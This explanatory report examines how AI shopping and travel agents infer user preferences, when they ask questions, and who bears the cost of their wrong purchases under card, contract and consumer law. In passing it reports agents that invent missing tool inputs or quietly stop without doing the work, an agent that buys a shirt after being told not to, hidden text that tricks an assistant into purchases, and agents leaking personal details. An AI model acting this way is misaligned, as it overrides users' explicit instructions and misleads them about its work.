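The traveller can state her wishes in the request, or the assistant can ask about them or infer them from her earlier choices. The most promising arrangement combines all three. She states her firm limits, and the assistant asks when a wrong guess would be worse for her than having to answer a question, then remembers her answers. Current agents are weakest at asking. They seldom ask about limits the user forgot to mention, and when they don't ask, they often break those limits.

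### Stating it in the request

A user can add "nonstop, under $300" to a flight request in a few seconds, so the assistant has these preferences before it searches. Gebreegziabher and colleagues found that agents follow a concrete preference more literally than a general value, and that badges on the page often override the general value.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents perform when part of an instruction is vague or missing. The benchmark has 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or producing a report from a log, each written in seven versions. One version is complete, and the other six leave the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the restrictions vague or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept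 to all the restrictions in the complete version.

| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept the restrictions | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered its questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
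| Restrictions vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Users may not notice when an agent hasn't been told their restrictions, because it finishes the task as often as ever while breaking them nearly every time. An agent without a goal usually fails visibly. The zero in the last row partly reflects the test's design, since an agent can't obey a rule it was never given, but even a vague mention of the restrictions raised success to about a third. Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use, then the result they want.

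The user can also write such limits down once. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* (2026) recommends giving a dot some instructions before it starts work, and OpenAI's built-in Custom Rules serve the same purpose. But few people would think to write a rule like "don't sort flights by price alone".

### When a question is worth asking

For choices she didn't foresee, the assistant has to guess or ask. It should ask when

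*p* × *L* > *k*

where *p* is the chance that its guess is wrong, *L* is what a wrong guess would cost her, and *k* is what the question costs her in attention and delay.

Suppose a wrong guess would cost her $8 and a question costs her $1, which is two minutes of her time at $30 an hour. If the assistant has a 40% chance of guessing wrong, the expected loss is $3.20, so it should ask. At a 5% chance, the expected loss is $0.40, so it should go ahead. The break-even chance of error is *k*/*L*, or 12.5%. With the $60 loss from the earlier flight example, even a 5% chance of error gives an expected loss of $3, so the assistant should ask.

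The rule applies as written only if asking her is certain to prevent the mistake. If a question prevents it with probability *q*, the left side becomes *q* × *p* × *L*. A vague question that works half the time is worth $1.60 in the 40% case, and the break-even value of *p* doubles to 25%. If she can easily undo the choice, *L* should be smaller.

A question is also useless if every possible answer leads to the same action. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) presents a method in which the agent asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the goal and improve what it does next. If all of Friday's flights are nonstop, the assistant doesn't need to ask about stops. This is a reason to search widely before asking. "A nonstop costs $90 more. Do you want it?" is easier to answer than "How do you feel about connections?"

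Estimating *p* is the hard part. An assistant that puts its chance of being wrong at 5% when it is really 40% will follow the rule exactly and still cost her an average of $2.20 by not asking.

### Do agents ask when they should?

Assistants mostly ask users too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, reviews several earlier tests. In NoisyToolBench, agents tended to make up missing inputs for a tool call instead of asking for them. In ClarifyMT-Bench, all ten models asked too rarely, and the problem got worse as conversations went on.

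When instructions in AM-Bench were incomplete, agents asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody answered these questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with the same system's average on the complete instruction. This estimate is generous because it assumes that asking one question recovers all the missing information.

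Even so, success with missing restrictions would have risen only from zero to 3.2%. Since agents succeeded about three-quarters of the time with complete instructions, they probably asked in only around 4% of these runs. With a missing goal, the estimated gain was 24 percentage points. An agent notices when it doesn't know what to produce, but nothing in the task shows it that a restriction is missing. It can overlook a dislike of stops in the same way, because the flight search works without that information. Methods that wait for a tool call to fail before asking would therefore miss it too.

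Vaguer requests don't always lead to more questions. Ji and colleagues gave coding agents instructions at four levels of clarity about what the user wanted. Claude Code with Anthropic's small Haiku model asked questions in 30.2% of runs at the clearest level and 63.1% at the third, but only 49.6% at the vaguest. When agents stopped, they almost always asked a question or quietly ended without doing the work, rather than refusing the task.

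The harness again made a large difference. One small OpenAI model asked the user questions roughly three times as often in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, as in an alternative called OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that an explicit tool for asking the user explains the gap. If they're right, developers could get existing models to ask more questions with fairly little effort, though the questions wouldn't necessarily be better.

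A test that rewards only asking would favour an agent that asks about everything. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, which therefore penalises needless questions as well as missed ones. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents a tool that can answer questions from the complete instruction, varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be, and measures the improvement per question. This is close to the measure needed to apply the rule, since it shows whether the questions were worth the interruption.

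### Training models to ask better questions

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models given only a prompt to ask when unsure either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers instead trained models with two rewards.

One reward scores how useful the question was. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

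reward = log P(correct answer, given the query and the reply) − log P(correct answer, given the query alone)

If the reply raises that probability from 20% to 80%, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, and if the probability doesn't change, the reward is zero. The other reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous, so that the model also learns when not to ask the user a question.

This method needs a correct answer for every training example. A factual question has one, but the right flight depends on the traveller. A developer could use the traveller's actual choice as the answer, but would need a record of choices people made for themselves.

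### Too many permission requests

Users quickly notice the burden of answering an assistant's questions. Early reviewers disagreed about how well OpenAI's dots handled permission. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, had "frequent issues with permissions" while testing a version he considered too buggy to recommend. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, thought the requests "felt natural" and liked the way his dot gradually asked for access to more tools. Neither review shows that dots asked too often, since Shipper's trouble may have been with permissions that didn't work.

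A user of ordinary ChatGPT makes a clearer complaint in *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum. The user describes approving every change to the properties of pages in Notion, a note-taking app, and always says yes. By the rule above, the user is right to object. If 1% of the changes are wrong and each mistake takes a dollar's worth of effort to fix, a prompt saves at most a cent's worth of effort on average, and reading it takes more effort than that.

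OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes ways to reduce repeated approval requests. Depending on the account and the action, the user may be able to allow future low-risk actions or choose "Always allow". Repeated requests are also a problem for Claude Duet, Anthropic's background agent, which is in limited preview and asks before every payment. In *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes the company calling approval fatigue "a serious issue".

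Permission requests and clarifying questions both draw on the user's limited attention, but they collect different information. When a user answers yes to "Buy this ticket?", the assistant learns that it may buy the ticket, but not whether she would have paid $90 more for a nonstop flight. If routine permission requests have already used up her patience, she may be unwilling to answer a clarifying question about that preference.

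### Learning from past choices

A question is more valuable if the assistant remembers the answer, because it can use that answer for later bookings. In the 5% case, a question costing $1 wasn't worth asking to prevent an expected loss of $0.40. If the user will make ten similar bookings and her answer applies to all of them, it prevents $4 of expected losses, so the assistant should ask.

The assistant can also learn without asking. Suppose 60% of travellers prefer nonstop flights. Those who do book one 80% of the time, and the others book one 30% of the time, perhaps because it leaves at a better hour. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a traveller doesn't really prefer nonstops after the assistant has seen her choose some herself:

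| Nonstop bookings so far | Chance that she doesn't prefer nonstops | Expected loss from guessing, at $8 a mistake | Best action if a question costs $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | $3.20 | Ask |
| One | 20% | $1.60 | Ask |
| Two | 8.6% | $0.69 | Book the nonstop |

Two of her own choices are enough in this example, though a direct answer from her would have been quicker. Bookings the assistant made by default shouldn't count.

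Some evidence suggests that knowing the user helps. Gebreegziabher and colleagues cite research in which human judges found models better aligned with users when the models had a description of the user. They also cite warnings that such descriptions can be brittle and introduce bias. In one experiment, asking models to play people with particular social identities made them much less accurate at spotting misinformation. An assistant that knows a customer's age and job may choose based on stereotypes about such people instead of the customer's own preferences.

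An assistant can also infer the wrong preference from correct facts. The agent that recommended a $601 business-class seat had read its user's finance emails accurately, but those emails didn't show what the user would pay for a flight. A booking history can mislead in the same way. Her nonstop flights may all have been business trips that her employer paid for, in which case the table's arithmetic would be badly wrong for a family holiday.

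Preferences also change. If one in five changes each year, only about half of those an assistant has stored will still be right after three years (0.8³ = 0.51). The assistant could record the date and circumstances of each choice and ask the user to confirm old ones before an expensive purchase, but this would bring back some of the questions that storing preferences was meant to avoid.

Memory also creates a privacy risk. Duet keeps information from past conversations until the user deletes the history or resets its memory. Pogorelec reports that disconnecting an app stops new access but doesn't erase what Duet has already retained from it. A traveller who disconnects her inbox might reasonably think the assistant no longer has information from her emails, even though a budget it inferred from them still affects her bookings.

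### What developers' written rules ask for

Companies also write general instructions for cases that no user has covered. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave, including how to handle ambiguity and irreversible actions.

The constitution relies mainly on judgment. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and consider standards that the user hasn't stated. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It should be especially cautious before a destructive action, because that is usually when a pause is most worth the delay. This guidance is close to the rule for asking when *L* is large, but it doesn't use numbers.

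The late-2025 version of the Model Spec puts more weight on what the user and the assistant have agreed beforehand. This "scope of autonomy" can cover which side effects are acceptable, such as spending up to some limit, and when the assistant should stop to clarify. Under the spec, the assistant should minimize side effects, particularly irreversible ones, and tell the user about them. When a request is ambiguous, it can state its assumptions or ask, depending on the situation.

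Both documents support pausing before buying a non-refundable ticket. Neither gives a reason to pause before the search, which is harmless and reversible but determines whether she hears about the nonstop flight. They also leave the model to estimate how much a stop in Denver would bother her. Nor does a written rule guarantee that a model will follow it. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested were hardly more cautious about irreversible changes than about reversible ones.

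Rules enforced by separate software are more dependable but much less precise. Duet can't trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves, and it must ask each time before making a payment or creating an account. These rules don't rely on an estimate of what the user wants, so they can't be used to choose between two flights.

### Showing the choice afterwards

If the assistant has already acted, a good report can still help the user undo a mistake and prevent the next one. Dots have a Recent Activity list, which Voorhees shows in his review. But a list of actions can leave out the choices the assistant made. For example, the user couldn't learn about the nonstop from the entry "Booked flight to Los Angeles".

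Karo (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners*, complains that dots "hide their reasoning", mainly because this makes it harder for beginners to learn. Showing the reasoning would help only to a limited extent, because an agent's stated reasons can hide the fact that a badge drove its choice. It is more useful for the agent to report facts the user can check: the option it bought, the best alternative on each point she might care about, and the assumptions it made. For the flight, the agent could do this in one sentence: "I assumed you'd accept a stop to save $90."

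The assistant can write that sentence only if it has found the $289 nonstop. In the earlier example it received only the five cheapest flights, so the developer would have to make it run a second, wider search. The extra search is a small burden compared with a wrong ticket.

A report's usefulness depends on how much of the assistant's work the user can still change. In the earlier flight example, she reversed 10% of mistakes, and her expected loss without review was $21.60. If a clear report let her reverse 50%, the loss would fall to $12. If she can't cancel the ticket, the report saves her no money on that booking and is useful only for helping her tell the assistant what to do next time.

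### Public audits of defaults

An outside audit repeats the same task many times, so it can reveal that an assistant never picks the least polluting flight, which a traveller couldn't discover from a few bookings. Arunasalam and colleagues have released the data and code from their 30 everyday tasks, so others could rerun the audit whenever a company changes its model. Gebreegziabher and colleagues have released their copied websites, which others could use to test browser agents in a similar way.

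Running thirty tasks 100 times each takes only 3,000 short answers per model. A hundred runs per task is enough to find strong defaults. If a model never picks an option in 100 runs, it probably picks that option less than 3% of the time. But 100 runs is too few to detect small changes between versions, since a shift from 50% to 60% would usually look like chance.

An audit can't establish which default is right, since the people in this one disagreed. But their answers can be used to estimate the chance that an assistant's guess is wrong, which the rule for asking requires but doesn't provide. If 28% of people choose the cleanest flight, an assistant that knows nothing about its user and books a cheaper one has about a 28% chance of being wrong. If a mistake costs $8, the expected loss is $2.24, so the assistant should ask. Developers could also use the answers to identify questions they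 can skip because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

Arunasalam and colleagues found no published set of tasks that represents what people delegate, and they surveyed only Americans. A useful public audit would need to cover a broader set of tasks and people and to test finished products as well as models.

### When several people share the task

All of these remedies assume one user with one set of wishes. Suppose the traveller is flying with a friend who doesn't mind stops. The flight with a stop would leave her $60 worse off overall, while the nonstop would cost him $90 more with no benefit to him. Their combined loss is smaller with the stop, but an assistant that works only for her would book the nonstop for both of them.

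An assistant usually works for one person. Reynar notes that the first dot each person gets works on that person's behalf. When a user asks it to book for herself and someone else, it can use its memory of her, her rules and her answers to its questions, but for the other person it has only what she happened to mention. Asking the other person as well would double the burden of the question and require a way to reach them.

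Adding up people's losses is contestable because it favours those who can afford to pay more to avoid something, and it would let a group's savings outweigh one member's need for a wheelchair-accessible seat. The assistant should treat needs and firm budget limits as fixed and balance only the remaining preferences. Where these still conflict, it could show both people the same two options and let them decide, perhaps with one paying part of the other's fare.

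An assistant cannot always ask everyone affected by a task what they would choose. In the audit's study-group task, the assistant could ask only the person who typed the request, not the ten students.

Remembering a user's past choices is also riskier when a task is shared with other people. If two people's assistants negotiate over a hotel and one reveals that its user has paid $400 a night before, the other can insist on the expensive room. An assistant that learns its user's preferences therefore needs to be careful about whom it shares them with.

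## Who bears the cost when an assistant makes the wrong choice?

The user usually pays for the assistant's mistake, unless a seller or a thief did something wrong. US card rules protect people against unauthorised charges and against sellers who don't deliver. Neither protection applies if an assistant buys a traveller a genuine ticket with a stop in Denver when she would have preferred a direct flight. It is less clear whether she is protected if the assistant broke her instructions or if somebody tricked it.

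### One ticket, three disputes

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a flight to Los Angeles on Friday, without saying that she prefers a nonstop, and it buys a $199 non-refundable ticket with a stop. The airline sold the ticket it described, so she can cancel only under the fare's terms. US rules require airlines to either hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours, but only for bookings made at least a week before departure. Someone who books on Saturday for the following Friday misses that cutoff by a day.

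In the second dispute, she had written "nonstop only" and the assistant bought a flight with a stop anyway. The airline still did nothing wrong, because it received an ordinary order from her account. She has a better complaint against the assistant's developer.

In the third, somebody deceived the assistant, and the outcome depends on who lied and what they got.

| What happened | Who probably pays | Main doubt |
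|---|---|---|
| The assistant followed the request, but she dislikes the ticket | She does | Little, unless the seller allows cancellation |
| It broke an explicit instruction | She does at first | Whether the assistant had authority, and whether she can recover from the developer |
| The seller misdescribed the flight | The seller | What the assistant actually read |
| A thief used card details that the assistant leaked | The bank or the merchant, apart from a small sum | Whether her bank blames her for sharing them |
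| Hidden text made the assistant buy from an honest shop | Unclear | The assistant had her access, but she never wanted the purchase |

### What card protection covers

A chargeback reverses a card payment after the customer disputes it. US law gives credit card users a right to dispute billing errors, which include goods that never arrive or don't match the agreement, but don't include a change of mind. Cardholders generally have 60 days from the first statement showing the error to write to the card company.

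Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe that someone is acting for her. An airline that receives an order from her signed-in account, with her saved card, has fairly good reason to believe this, so the cap may not apply when her assistant books the wrong flight.

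Under the official interpretation of the debit card rules, a consumer who lends her card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable for what that person spends, even beyond the amount she allowed, until she tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. It is unclear how this applies to software, which isn't a person. A bank could argue that the consumer made the payment herself because the assistant was only her way of paying. She could reply that she can't have authorised a purchase she had expressly forbidden.

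Bank of America, Capital One, ING and others have warned that customers may have to pay if they authorise an assistant to buy something and it misunderstands them, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares using an assistant to handing someone your credit card. It names American Express as the only card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. But according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026), American Express told customers in November that agents signing in with their credentials might no longer be able to connect. Customers relying on the protection should therefore check which agents it covers.

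Visa plans to keep applying its essential tests of whether the consumer meant to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Jack Forestell, its chief product and strategy officer, told Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, that this might change if both sides acted properly but "something happened in the middle". An assistant that ignores a user's instruction to book "nonstop only" fits that description, and Visa's response so far is to collect better data about each transaction. Steele reports that ChatGPT Wallet, which makes the user approve each purchase, leaves existing card protections in place for eligible disputes. However, that approval may make it harder for the user to show that a purchase was unauthorised.

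### Google's signed records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to supply evidence for disputes over who bears the cost of an agent's mistake. Its central record is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. The first version had an Intent Mandate for the user's conditions, a Cart Mandate for the exact goods and a Payment Mandate for the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* reorganises these into a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Each can be open, setting conditions, or closed, covering one exact purchase.

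If the traveller won't be there to approve the ticket, the process runs like this:

1. Her assistant turns the request into conditions, such as "Chicago to Los Angeles, Friday, up to $300".
2. Separate software, which can't itself be a language model, shows her the conditions. She approves them, which creates the signed open mandates. These name the assistant's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them, and should expire soon.
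3. The assistant finds a flight, and the airline signs a checkout listing what it will sell and for how much.
4. The assistant signs closed mandates for that checkout. They contain its hash, a short code computed from the contents, so any later change to the checkout would show.
5. Her wallet provider checks the payment against her conditions and releases a payment credential. The airline checks the checkout against them too. Ordinary code has to do both checks.
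6. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the user is present, she sees the finished checkout at step 4 and approves it herself. In a later dispute, an investigator can recompute the hash and match the receipts to the mandates to establish what each party saw and agreed to.

This could help a lot with the second dispute. AP2 lets developers define new kinds of conditions, so a developer could add "maximum stops: 0". An airline that followed the protocol would then have to reject the $199 checkout before taking any money.

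In the first dispute, however, the $199 ticket meets every condition she signed. The signatures would prove that she authorised the purchase, but not that she would have chosen that flight. The assistant also drafts the conditions, and the protocol doesn't cover how it works out what she wants. If it leaves out her dislike of stops and she signs without noticing, the incomplete conditions become part of the evidence against her.

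A guide to disputes in the first version of AP2 has the same gap. It covers an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red, both when the user approved the cart and when the purchase broke her signed conditions, but it doesn't cover a purchase that meets the conditions and still isn't what she would have chosen. The guide isn't binding, since each payment network sets its own liability rules. If the user approved the blue shoes, the key evidence is the cart she signed. But people often approve things without reading them, so her signature is much better evidence that she agreed to the purchase than that she chose blue.

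The first version also let a merchant bring the user back into the decision. In its example, a user wants two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000, and three kinds of seat qualify. The seller can ask her to choose or sell her the cheapest of these. It has to weigh the risk of losing the sale against the risk of an unhappy customer, so it may end up making the choice she left open.

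Outside such a protocol, the evidence is scattered across several companies. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 "but do not buy it". The agent orders one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through her account, the payment service can show the charge, and the agent's developer can show her instruction. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The developer, which she wants to blame, may also hold the only proof that she told the agent not to buy.

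Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had authorized an agent to act for them. It wouldn't expressly require a single chain of evidence connecting the developer, the shop and the payment service.

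### What the law says about electronic agents

Forty-nine US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. It defines an electronic agent as a program that initiates actions or responds to records without a person's review. Under section 14, such agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. A traveller whose assistant buys a ticket therefore can't get out of the contract just because she never saw it.

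Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistaken order placed with the other side's electronic agent if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also report the error promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. Someone who typed 11 instead of 1 when buying tickets, on a site with no confirmation page, could use this rule.

Section 10 fits an assistant's mistake badly because it refers to an error "made by the individual", and here the assistant made the error. Most airline sites also show a review page, which gives a chance to correct the order even if the assistant clicks past it. Where section 10 doesn't apply, the ordinary law of mistake does, and it generally helps a buyer only if the seller had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. An airline might suspect a mistake in an order for 200 seats,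 but it has no reason to suspect one in an order for a single ticket through Denver.

Under the drafters' comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and the person who uses it is responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw programs that might act autonomously, and expected courts to take that autonomy into account. A judge could therefore treat a modern assistant differently, but the default is that the user is responsible, which favours the airline.

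### When the company's software misleads the customer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned software run by the seller. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow applications after travel.

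Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

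The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning helps with the third dispute. If an airline's chatbot wrongly tells the traveller's assistant that a fare is refundable, the airline can't easily blame the chatbot. The traveller would still have to persuade a court that her assistant's reliance on the statement counts as her own. The court didn't decide what a developer owes a user whose own assistant chooses badly, though its reasoning suggests that blaming the software would be a weak defence.

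### Stronger protection in Europe

Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This settles much of the dispute over an unwanted pair of headphones or shoes, whether the buyer or the assistant chose them. The right doesn't apply to flights, or to hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

EU and UK consumer law both entitle customers to a refund if a trader added an extra through a default they had to reject. This rule covers flights, so a customer whose assistant left a pre-ticked insurance box alone could reclaim the premium. EU and US air travel rules also forbid selling optional extras this way.

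Under EU and UK payment law, a bank's log showing that someone used a card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. But banks often ask customers to confirm online payments in an app, and a customer who does so without looking closely has probably authorised the payment. UK credit card users can also claim against the card company for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000, but only if the seller broke the contract or misrepresented the item. None of these rules requires anyone to refund a correctly described flight just because an assistant chose it poorly.

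### May a website refuse the user's agent?

The shop or airline may not want the assistant on its site. In the leading US case, Amazon (2025) told the AI company Perplexity that agents had to act transparently in its store, and accused it of disguising the agent in its Comet browser as Google Chrome. Perplexity called such legal threats "bullying", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Amazon sued in November 2025 and in March 2026 won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept Comet's assistant out of customers' accounts.

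The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing computers without authorisation, and on a similar California law. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges concluded the customer was accessing Amazon, with the assistant as her tool, because Comet runs on her own machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but on the evidence before the court those servers never contacted Amazon's.

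The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court kept its ruling narrow. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the assistant's actions, "including tort claims", and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

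The ruling may not protect every kind of agent. A dot or a Grok Bot can browse from a computer in its developer's cloud, so the developer's machine contacts the shop rather than the customer's. A court could still decide that the customer is accessing the site, but it would have to extend the ruling's reasoning.

On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and blocked Meta's assistant Muse from its store. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) notes that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. This shifts some of the risk to customers, because they are the ones who agreed to Amazon's terms. The law professor Eric Goldman,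 commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users.

Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. It argues that shopping agents should respect a store's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. Meta replies that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon's security concerns are plausible, given the agents that handed personal details to a test shop, but the company also has a commercial interest in customers seeing its own recommendations.

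Other companies are split on whether to allow AI agents. Shopify welcomed Muse, according to Goswami (2026) in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, and Walmart's site accepts agents. United Airlines changed its terms in November to require written permission for AI agents, while still letting search engines index its public pages (Southern, 2026, *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*). According to Steele, the policy also covers agents that reach United through travel agencies and aggregators.

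If the traveller's assistant obeys the ban in United's terms without telling her, she won't know that it left out United's flights. If it ignores the ban, she may be the one breaking an agreement.

### Who could have prevented the mistake?

The companies mostly take positions that reflect what they stand to lose. Banks worry about fraud claims and stress the permission that customers gave. Merchants want proof that will hold up in a chargeback dispute, and PayPal promotes AP2's mandates as "dispute-grade evidence". Perplexity presents its agent's access to websites as a matter of user choice. Civil liberties groups took a similar position on the hacking laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* describes a brief that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed, urging the court to reject Amazon's reading of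 those laws. If that argument wins, agents can keep using websites, but their users will still have to pay for bad purchases.

There is a good case for making developers pay when an assistant breaks an explicit instruction. If a traveller writes "nonstop only" and the assistant books a flight with a connection, she has done what she could, and the airline couldn't see her instruction. The developer can test for such failures and fix them for all users. Developers would probably respond by raising prices or asking users for approval more often. Some users would also make false claims, though a signed record of the user's conditions would expose most of them.

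The case for making the developer refund a traveller is much weaker if she never mentioned stops. A developer that had to refund every disappointing choice would also be paying when people simply changed their minds. A short period of free cancellation after a purchase made without human review would resolve many of these disputes at less cost, provided that the assistant told her about the stop when it reported the booking. Airlines would resist this for last-minute seats, which they may not be able to sell again.
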